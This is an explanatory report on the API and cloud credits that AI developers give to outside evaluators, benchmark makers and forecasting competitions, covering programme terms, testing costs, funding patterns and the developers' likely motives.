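# Free compute and API credits from AI developers to outside evaluators and forecasting competitions: motives, effects and safeguards

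## What are donated credits, and who gives them to whom?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models and also give some away. Some of this free access goes to people who measure the models: nonprofits that test them for dangerous abilities, groups that write benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), university researchers, and the organisers of competitions in which AI systems forecast real events. It usually comes as credits, which are prepaid allowances of model use that work only with the company that issued them.

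Thorough testing of a current model can cost more than a small research group can afford, and credits make some of that testing possible. They also make the group dependent on the company whose model it tests. The main dispute about donated credits is whether that dependence changes what the group tests or publishes.

### How outsiders test a model, and what it costs

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone with enough hardware can run those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own machines. Customers pay to use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet.

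A tester writes a program that sends the model a task as text, collects the reply and scores it, for example by comparing a number with the right answer or by running code the model wrote to see whether it works. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, testers usually repeat every task several times and average the scores. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long jobs on a computer, involve far more requests and text, because each step of the job is a new request that normally includes a record of the earlier steps.

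Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. They usually charge more for the tokens a model produces, including any reasoning before its answer, than for the tokens a customer sends. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, with five runs per task and 100,000 tokens per run, would use 250 million tokens and cost $2,500 for each model tested. Doubling the length of the runs would double the bill, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that the cost of evaluation rises with the amount of computing a model spends on its answers. Some of this spending is avoidable. Hugging Face also describes work by Perlitz and colleagues that cut the computing needed for HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of the models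 nearly unchanged.

Developers state credits in dollars at list price, the price an ordinary customer pays. A $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 to a researcher who would otherwise have bought the tokens, but it costs the developer only the marginal cost of serving those extra tokens.

Credits are much more restricted than money. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, the holder cannot exchange them for cash, transfer them to anyone else or spend them on a different service, and they normally expire after a year. Anthropic's *Credit Terms* are much the same, and add that a customer who closes the account loses any remaining credits. So a tester with $1,000 of OpenAI credit cannot use it to test Anthropic's model, Claude, pay a research assistant with it, or save it for a model released in two years.

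Cloud compute credits are similar but less restrictive. They buy computing time from a single provider, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, which the recipient can use to run many different models, including open-weight ones, or programs unrelated to language models.

### Gifts, purchases and exchanges

Credits are one of several ways a developer can support the people who measure its models. The table compares credits with the others. A system card, listed in the third row, is the document in which a developer reports the tests behind a model release.

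| Form of support | What the recipient gets | What the developer gets | Gift or purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Free use of the developer's public models, up to a dollar limit | Outside research on its own models, reports of faults, a place in published comparisons | Gift, unless the terms ask for something back |
| Cloud compute credits | Free computing time for many models and programs | Research teams that build on its cloud and may later pay for it | Gift, unless the terms ask for something back |
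| Free early access | Use of a model before its release | Findings while there is still time to act on them, and an outside check to cite in the system card | Neither: an exchange without a fee |
| Commissioned benchmark | A fee for writing tasks and a scoring method | A measuring tool made to order, with whatever rights the contract grants | Purchase |
| Paid evaluation contract | A fee for testing a particular model | Results on that model from an outside organisation | Purchase |
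| Cash donation | Money for any purpose, including tests of a rival's models | Goodwill, but no agreed return | Gift |

For the gifts, the third column lists what a developer can reasonably hope for. Only the purchases oblige the recipient to deliver it.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, sells both kinds of service. Its *Funders* page lists donations and contracts separately. The contract list includes OpenAI, for the development of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind and xAI, for model evaluations. No AI developer is on the donor list, which starts at $70,000. Epoch AI says it tries to charge at least what industry consultants charge, to avoid subsidising its partners. The buyer still has a good deal of power under a paid contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,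 a paper from November 2026, argues that frontier companies currently control the terms of outside evaluation and that these arrangements can create conflicts of interest.

Credits that come with conditions can be closer to barter than to a donation. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, for example, gives credits to researchers who want to use Claude in their own field. The programme's rules of February 2026 give Anthropic a perpetual licence to train models on everything the researchers send and receive with the credits. The researchers also take part in surveys and interviews, and let the company use their names and pictures in its advertising. The terms that Anthropic publishes for safety researchers contain no such clauses.

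Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2024) slides list $20,000 in Azure credits and $50,000 in unrestricted funding for each award in a round for American universities that serve minority students. Recipients could use the cash, but not the credits, to pay a salary or buy tokens from a competitor.

Credits also differ from cash in how much control the evaluator has over them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages and settings, and recorded who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind each one. It classed philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot take the money back at will during the funded period, and credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them at will. By this measure,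 $10,000 in credits gives an evaluator less control than $10,000 in cash, even if the evaluator would spend all the cash on the same company's tokens.

### The standing programmes

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives API credits to researchers studying how to deploy AI responsibly, how to reduce its risks, and how it affects society. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in credits, which last twelve months and work with any of the company's public models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation, or a nonprofit that does research, and the company particularly wants to help people with little funding. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive about four to six weeks later.

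The credits can't be renewed. A researcher who uses them up or lets them expire has to file a new application and report on progress so far. A researcher who moves to another university also has to apply again, because the credits stay with the original account and institution.

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research papers about its API, saying that outsiders should be able to evaluate its products and find their weaknesses. It asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately, but it does not ask to see papers before publication. It reserves the right to take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a paper deals with security or misuse. The policy is old; its sample wording for disclosing AI help still names GPT-3, a model from 2020.

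Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is narrower, supporting only work on AI safety and alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) on topics the company considers high priority. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* sets the normal award at $1,000, with more in "rare special cases". Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They receive thousands a month, do not reply to unsuccessful applicants and may reject any application without giving a reason. Groups with many members share one account and can send an updated application if their needs change. The page has no clause on publication and gives no separate expiry date, so the one-year default in the company's general credit terms presumably applies.

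Two of Anthropic's conditions affect people who test models. The credits cover only the standard public models, because the company keeps unreleased ones for a very small number of pre-deployment testing partners. Recipients also get no automatic exemption from the usage policy. A researcher who studies jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) has to send the kind of request that the company's enforcement team looks for, and the team will treat that account like any other. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and others can apply to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI's usage policies also bind safety researchers, who can appeal if they think the company suspended them by mistake.

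Google has two schemes. The Gemini Academic Program gives API credits and higher rate limits (caps on how many requests an account can send in a given time) to faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions, so an independent nonprofit evaluator with no academic standing seems not to qualify. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* puts evaluations and benchmarks first among the subjects Google wants to support, ahead of scientific discovery and robotics. It states no amount or duration for the credits, but does state that Google grants and removes them "at Google's discretion". A copy of the page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June 2026 has the same terms.

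The second scheme covers computing time on Google Cloud. Google's *Application guidelines* allow faculty and postdoctoral researchers a single award of up to $5,000, and PhD students up to $1,000 a year. Applicants submit a research proposal with a cost estimate and wait six to eight weeks. Faculty cannot renew, but a researcher who refers two qualified colleagues to the programme can qualify for a new grant. Research institutions may apply only if they are nonprofit, according to Google's eligibility page. Neither scheme's pages set a rule on publication.

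Microsoft's main credit programme for academics, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, has closed. In the 2023 round, Microsoft offered up to $20,000 in Azure credits, which winners had to spend by the end of January 2024, and access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Lead applicants had to be full-time faculty with a non-commercial project. Under the terms in *How to apply*, Microsoft could publicise their names and the content of their proposals, and offered them no feedback. The successor scheme, *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*, looks more like joint research than a grant, because each of the twelve university projects listed has a named Microsoft researcher as a partner.

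None of these programme pages gives a developer the right to approve or block a paper. Developers still have power over recipients because they choose whom to support, do not promise to support them again, and enforce their own usage policies.

The sums are small, since $1,000 would cover only two fifths of the made-up benchmark run above. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered more to people who use their models for science than to people who study the models. Anthropic's science programme offered up to $20,000 when it opened, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI announced free ChatGPT accounts for 100,000 academics, part of a commitment of more than $250 million, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*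 (2026) equated each account with a year of a $200-a-month subscription, or $2,400, and noted that the offer was not aimed at people who study AI itself. The comparison with API credits is rough, because a ChatGPT account is a poor substitute for them in large automated tests. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* listed the older credit programme as still running.

Some awards are much larger, mostly in the form of cloud credits. Microsoft offered up to three projects as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits for scientific "grand challenges" such as drug discovery, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The offer was part of a US government pilot that shares AI resources with researchers.

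### Who receives support

The recipients range from full-time evaluators to hobbyists who enter a tournament:

- A safety evaluator: METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies but makes use of "significant free tokens" from them.
- A benchmark maker: Epoch AI sells benchmarks and evaluations to developers, and in July 2026 received $600,000 for its computing budget from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.
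- An academic group: Diyi Yang of Stanford, whom Google features on its Gemini research page for tests of how pop-up windows distract the model, also leads one of Microsoft's twelve projects, on the risks of AI agents working together.
- A forecasting competition: Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered entrants API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic and a prize pool of $58,000.

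METR does not say how many free tokens it gets. If it gets nearly enough to test frontier agents frequently, they cannot have come from a programme that normally limits credits to $1,000. The best-known evaluators therefore probably get their most important support through private arrangements, whose terms are not on the public programme pages.

### How much testing outsiders do, and who funds it

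The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* listed all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and identified the organisation that carried out each one, along with that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, and others did the remaining 165 or so. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' system cards, and some of them receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate.

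The researchers also tested whether funding was more concentrated than chance allocation would produce, since a few funders will look prominent by luck in any small field. It was significantly more concentrated, around a recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The comparison does not show whether the funders influence any results.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, describes the same small field from the evaluators' side. It lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private organisations, and the American and British government institutes, CAISI and AISI, among the public ones. According to the paper, evaluators today depend on the companies' goodwill.

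System cards are a partial record, though, because developers write them and choose which tests to mention. A university group that buys tokens, tests a public model and posts its own paper may never appear in one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting on these subjects sparse and often superficial. The first study therefore shows how little outside testing developers cite, and the total amount of outside testing is larger.

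The funding links are even harder to trace, because the study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, and those disclosures can easily omit credits. METR reports receiving free tokens but gives no figure, and Epoch AI's list of contracts may leave out anything under $30,000, which is thirty times the standard award from OpenAI or Anthropic.

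## Why do evaluators and competition organisers accept them?

Evaluators accept credits because tokens are expensive and they have to buy more each time a developer releases a model worth testing, even though they can use the same set of tasks for a year or more. Competition organisers accept credits because entrants otherwise pay for their own tokens, and many have no budget.

### What a round of testing costs

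Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 agent tasks five times, and each run uses 1 million tokens at an average price of $10 per million. The 1,000 runs would cost $10,000 for one model and $80,000 for eight. Repeating the tests every quarter to keep up with new releases would cost $320,000 a year. The standard $1,000 credit from OpenAI or Anthropic would cover a tenth of one round of testing for one model.

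*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of real evaluation costs. The academic team tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. The runs averaged about 115,000 tokens, much shorter than those in the example. Even so, the researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project, and ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Their acknowledgements list grants from philanthropic funders and Princeton, and OpenAI API credits, which could not have paid for runs of a Claude model.

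Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found from the leaderboard's cost records that running one agent once through the set of benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. A single task in one coding benchmark could cost 8 cents or $32, depending on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. The most expensive single run of a whole benchmark cost $2,829. Some tests cost even more, such as PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which Hugging Face puts at about $9,500 per agent. OpenAI, which wrote PaperBench, also made a cheaper version because many groups could not afford the full one.

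The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on much longer jobs. One job, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute normally made ten runs per model, so testing each Claude model would have cost about $850.

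AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, so its tokens cost about $2,000. The institute also spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which API credits could not have paid for.

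The $85 run works out at 85 cents per million tokens, less than a tenth of the price in the example, and the academics' total at about $16 per million. Caching probably explains part of the difference, because developers charge much less for text their servers have just processed, such as the history an agent resends at every step. The table shows how much the example depends on the price per million tokens.

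| Average price per million tokens | One model | Eight models | Eight models, four times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.85 (Claude runs by AISI) | $850 | $6,800 | $27,200 |
| $10 (the example) | $10,000 | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| $16 (Kapoor and colleagues) | $16,000 | $128,000 | $512,000 |

An evaluator with the lowest costs could pay for a year of testing from an ordinary research grant, while for one with the highest costs the tokens would cost more than several salaries.

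### Falling prices and longer tests

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of achieving a given benchmark score is falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. This reduces the price of running a 200-question exam from $60 to 8 cents.

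*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) draws on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, where costs fell by about 47% a quarter. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of a roughly threefold fall a year for a mathematics competition, and others of up to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

Evaluators of frontier models get little of this saving, because the fall in prices comes largely from new, cheap models that match the scores of older ones. An evaluator who wants to know what the best model can do has to pay that model's current price.

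The tests have also become longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens an agent needs for cybersecurity and software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. As models improve, they solve all the short tasks, so evaluators have to replace them with longer ones to tell strong models from weak ones. At a constant price per token, moving from hour-long to week-long tasks would multiply the cost by roughly a thousand.

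The net effect is hard to measure because evaluators rarely publish their yearly bills. Hugging Face puts the cost of the original HELM study in 2022 at roughly $100,000 for 30 models, or about $3,300 each. The 2025 agent leaderboard cost about $4,400 per model. The comparison is rough because the two projects ran different tests, but three years of steep price falls clearly did not make a broad evaluation cheap.

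The cyber tests show both effects more directly. On Zero Energy, the median cost of success fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a successful run still cost two to five times as much as the $85 Claude run on the older, easier network. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had raised testing costs at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and that such costs were becoming difficult for startups and academic labs. On this evidence, repeating an old test has become much cheaper, while the cost of keeping up with the frontier has probably stayed level or risen.

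Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that the useful time to find a new ability is while testing is still expensive, because an ability that only the most expensive model has today will soon be cheap enough for almost anyone to use. An evaluator that waited a year for prices to fall would save money but might find the ability only after it was widely available. Cottier thought thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

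### What the extra tokens buy

An evaluator with few tokens can still test a model, but the result will be less certain and may be too low. Repeated runs deal with the uncertainty. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks. After one run per task, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 7 percentage points either way. Five runs per task bring that down to about 3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times the tokens. (Repeats remove only the luck of individual runs. If the 200 tasks are a poor sample of the work that matters, more runs will not help.)

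Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. The repeated runs were useful when Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI's runs averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Chance could not easily explain the 10-point gap, which Epoch AI attributed to differences in how the two organisations had set up the test.

Repeated runs can also show that an agent is unreliable. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole agent leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

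More tokens also allow stronger elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task, performance on software benchmarks rose by about 25%. On AISI's own cyber tasks, the length of job that the best models could complete 80% of the time was estimated at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. A safety evaluator with a small budget could therefore report that a model cannot do something dangerous when it only ran out of tokens. Using 10 million tokens per run would raise the cost of the example to $100,000 per model.

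Using more compute does not always help, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

Some developers offer higher rate limits along with credits, as Google does for academics. The billion tokens in the example would take almost a week to process at 100,000 tokens a minute, but a little over eight hours at 2 million. An evaluator who wants to publish while a model is still new may need the higher limit as much as the credits.

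Evaluators can also use fewer tokens. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are little help in telling which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the rankings mostly intact. In one of the hardest checks, with agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs in the right order, but they were much worse at predicting the actual scores. They are therefore useful for a leaderboard, but of little use to someone who needs to know whether a model can break into a network at all. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test only until the result is precise enough. These methods let evaluators do more with each credit, but the savings are far smaller than the hundredfold savings that researchers found for older question-and-answer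 tests.

### Entry for people without budgets

For a graduate student, $1,000 in credits can determine whether a project happens. The same is true for many people who enter forecasting competitions. A forecasting bot answers many questions over a season, often searching for news and calling a model several times for each one. Without credits, entrants pay for all of this themselves, even if they win nothing.

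The organiser wants many entrants using the best models, because a contest among cheap models would reveal little about how well AI can forecast. It could pay for the entrants' tokens itself, but that soon becomes expensive. Giving 50 entrants $500 each would have cost Metaculus $25,000 in spring 2026, more than two fifths of its prize pool. Credits from developers let the organiser subsidise entrants and keep the prizes.

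### Cash grants for compute

Evaluators have trouble recovering these costs because most of the people who benefit from a good test never pay for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026) present a simple model of this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark of validity B, and let C(I) be the cost of investing I in it. Society would do best if the benchmark's maker maximised V(B) − C(I), but the maker captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I) and invests less. If α were one fifth, the maker would stop spending when another dollar would still produce about $5 of public value. The paper does not measure α, so the model shows that investment falls short but not by how much. Credits reduce the part of C(I) spent on running models, but not the part spent on experts who write and check the tasks, which Esposito and Zhang expect to rise as models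 improve.

A philanthropic grant can cover the same shortfall. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 compute grant to Epoch AI in July 2026 would pay for nearly two years of the runs in the example, or about ten weeks if each run used 10 million tokens. Even with such funding, Epoch AI relies on outside results for some benchmarks that it would find "prohibitively expensive" to run itself.

The biggest advantage of cash is that every developer accepts it, whereas a developer's competitors have no reason to accept its credits. The evaluator in the example can test all eight models with $80,000 in cash, but $80,000 in OpenAI credits would pay for very thorough tests of OpenAI's models and no tests of the others, which can leave gaps in a comparison.

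An evaluator can combine credits from several developers, but each grant has its own application, expiry date and limit, and some developers may refuse. With cash, an evaluator can also pay for access to a new model on the day of its release, or rent hardware for open-weight models and for tests that involve training a model from scratch.

A funder who pays list price for tokens is giving philanthropic money to AI developers, who could supply the same tokens for less. If the developers give the tokens away, that money can pay for staff instead. This is a strong reason for an evaluator with little cash to accept credits.

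An evaluator can refuse credits more easily if it has other income. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and the compute grant is less than 3% of that. An organisation with that much unrestricted money could pay for a good deal of testing without credits, though it would have to spend less on other things. A student whose whole research budget is a $1,000 credit could not pay for any testing without it.

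## Why do AI developers give them away?

Providing $80,000 of model use costs a developer less than $80,000, which helps to explain why developers give credits instead of money. It is harder to establish why they give anything to the people who test their models. Developers have stated some of their reasons, and outsiders have to infer the rest from who gets credits, for which models and on what conditions.

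### The gap between price and cost

If a developer gives an evaluator $80,000 in credits and its marginal cost is 30% of list price, the gift costs the developer $24,000. An evaluator who would have bought the same tokens anyway saves $80,000, or $3.33 for every dollar the developer spends. The gift is worth less to an evaluator who would have bought only $20,000 of tokens. It saves that evaluator $20,000 in cash, and the other $60,000 in credits covers testing that the evaluator could not afford or did not think worth the price.

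Thirty percent is a plausible figure for OpenAI in late 2025. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, reported that in October 2025 OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue after paying to run its models for paying users, up from roughly 35% in January 2024. At the earlier rate, the same gift would have cost OpenAI about $52,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the increase to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription, and reports that Anthropic was expected to keep 53% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a less profitable case, with running costs of $4 billion on revenue of $6 billion.

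These figures are averages, and the cost of one more token can be much higher or lower depending on how busy the machines are. OpenAI's figure also covers corporate and consumer products together (Fortune, 2025), so it mixes API sales with ChatGPT subscriptions.

*SnowballCost* (2026), a study of what long responses cost the companies that serve them, gives a simple formula for this. Over a period of T seconds, profit is

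π = T(r × q − κ)

where r is the revenue per token, q is the number of tokens produced per second, and κ is the cost per second of keeping the machine available. Take a machine that costs 1 cent a second and sells tokens at $10 per million. It breaks even at 1,000 tokens a second. At 3,333 tokens a second, the cost per token is 30% of the price.

The cost in this formula depends on time, not on how many tokens the machine produces. If customers buy 2,000 tokens a second and the machine has room for 1,333 more, giving those away costs the developer little more than extra electricity. If customers would have bought all 3,333, every free token replaces a sale, and $80,000 in credits costs the developer $80,000 in revenue.

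| Situation | Cost to the developer of $80,000 in credits |
|---|---|
| Idle machines that it has already paid for | Close to zero |
| Marginal cost of 30% (OpenAI's average, October 2025) | $24,000 |
| Marginal cost of 47% (Anthropic's expected average, end of 2025) | $37,600 |
| Marginal cost of 67% (the case from Epoch AI) | About $53,000 |
| Full machines, with customers waiting to pay list price | $80,000 |

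Tests that require very long answers from a model may cost more than these averages suggest. *SnowballCost* notes that the cost per token rises with the length of a request if the request runs alone on a machine and slows down as it grows. Running other customers' requests on the same machine can offset this increase.

Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares it to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. About 70% of its main computing deals by value cannot be cancelled, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). In a quarter with weak demand, free tokens would therefore add very little to its costs.

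In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals, as *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much, a 30% marginal cost would become 60%, and the gift would cost $48,000. Outsiders can't determine the true figure, because Strauss and O'Reilly found that Anthropic's filing didn't give its cost per token or how much of its capacity was in use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a rough upper limit for the previous quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing and had $11.6 billion in revenue. Serving customers therefore cost it at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue on average.

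The ban on resale protects the developer's other sales. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for model use, points out that the ban prevents a second-hand market in tokens, so a developer can give tokens to a university and still charge a bank full price.

Even at list price, the sums are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $80,000 every 37 seconds. If it made 2,000 awards of $1,000 every month, it would give away $24 million a year at list price, or about three hours' revenue. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain the $1,000 limit well. The staff time needed to review thousands of applications and the risk of misuse may matter more, although Anthropic has not said so.

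### Outside proof that a model is good

Buyers struggle to judge an AI model until they have used it for some time, so they rely partly on published scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as a stand-in for abilities that customers cannot assess directly. A good score from an outside evaluator is more convincing than one from the developer, because the outsider was free to publish a bad one.

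A developer that wanted this kind of proof would give well-known evaluators credits for its strongest models around the time of a release. It would quote the results but not ask for a veto over them, because a veto would make good results less convincing. The standing programmes give developers no veto, but they are otherwise a poor way to get proof, since $1,000 buys few runs on an expensive model and most applicants have no reputation that would impress a buyer. Larger private arrangements, such as METR's free tokens, suit this purpose better. So does buying a benchmark outright, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

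The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims or build confidence in them. Its report on these assessments covers safety but not general performance. Developers may also give credits to get proof of a model's abilities, but this is an inference.

### Information about weaknesses

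Outside testers find faults, which cost a developer less to fix if it learns of them early. OpenAI states this motive in its publication policy.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's test may discover an error in the original code, a bias in the scoring, or a model whose answers change with small differences in wording. They can also attack a model's safeguards with methods the developer did not think of, and provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects, or extra staff during a busy period of testing. The Forum is describing assessments that developers arrange, but a researcher with credits could do some of the same work on a public model.

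This does not seem to be the main purpose of the credits, because developers don't make it easy for recipients to attack their models. Anthropic and OpenAI hold recipients to the ordinary usage policies, so a researcher who tests jailbreaks risks losing the account. Both companies have good reason to be careful, since a criminal could apply for credits and call the work research. But these rules make the credits better suited to finding subtle faults, such as inconsistent or biased answers, than to breaking safeguards.

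### A place in visible rankings

A leaderboard can help a developer only if it lists the developer's models. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market with six model makers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. The customers choose models partly by published score, and the funders put more money into developers with high scores. The researchers wrote those links into the simulation, so it can't show what a high rank is worth to a real company.

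The simulation also keeps each model maker's best score to date, assuming that companies report their scores this way in public. Under that rule, another test can raise a company's published score but never lower it. A developer takes more risk with an evaluator such as Epoch AI, which averages repeated runs.

The gifts to forecasting competitions are consistent with a wish for visibility, because they are spread over many entrants and support comparisons in which the donor's rivals also appear. Metaculus announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated credits for a tournament with $30,000 in prizes. To request credits, entrants had to describe a bot they had built or planned and estimate how many tokens it would need. The organisers hoped to support "most, if not all" of the ideas. They told entrants that the credits would lower their costs and make stronger bots possible, but gave no reason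 from either donor. The donations would look the same if the developers wanted to attract programmers or simply thought the contest worthwhile.

### New customers

People tend to keep using the tools they learned on, so free credits may bring a developer paying customers later. A $1,000 award costs the developer $300 if the marginal cost is 30% of the price. A customer who spends $100,000 a year brings in $70,000 after the cost of serving the tokens, enough to pay for 233 awards. Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 customers above that level, compared with 950 in September 2025. Developers already give up revenue to win and keep customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

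A developer with this motive would favour scientists, students and programmers who might bring its products into a laboratory or company, and would want publicity and information about how they use the model. Anthropic's science programme, with its surveys, training licence and advertising rights, fits this description closely. OpenAI's free ChatGPT accounts for academics also fit, since each one introduces a researcher to a product that other people pay for.

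Winning customers is a less convincing explanation for the credits for safety research. Anthropic limits them to safety topics and does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, so it has not arranged the programme to win as many customers as it can. The credits may still produce some customers, because they make researchers familiar with Claude.

### Safety commitments and legal expectations

Several developers have published safety frameworks under which they test a model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, that process can include outside assessments. Developers also face some legal pressure. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

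A developer trying to meet these obligations would choose a few qualified assessors, give them a model before its release, and record what they found. Anthropic's small group of pre-deployment testing partners fits this description better than the recipients of its ordinary credits do. A student's paper on a released model comes too late to inform the decision to release it, so these obligations explain private arrangements with evaluators much better than they explain the $1,000 awards.

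### Goodwill

Companies seldom say they are giving something away to please regulators or the public, so outsiders have to infer this motive from how a company presents its gifts. A developer that wanted goodwill would announce the gift, spread it among many recipients and value it at list price.

OpenAI's academic programme of 100,000 free accounts has the first two features. If the company counted its whole $250 million commitment at list price, and its marginal cost was 30% of that price, it would spend about $75 million to deliver the commitment. Microsoft made its largest offer of credits through a US government programme, where officials would have seen it.

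Gifts to evaluators get much less publicity, sometimes only a brief acknowledgement from the recipient. A company could still hope to improve its reputation among the evaluators themselves.

### Support for safety research

This is the motive that developers state most plainly, in the descriptions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for researchers. Anthropic also has a legal reason to care about more than profit, because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its stock-market listing, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose. That purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes sincere support more likely but does not prove it, since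 a company could meet the duty without giving evaluators anything.

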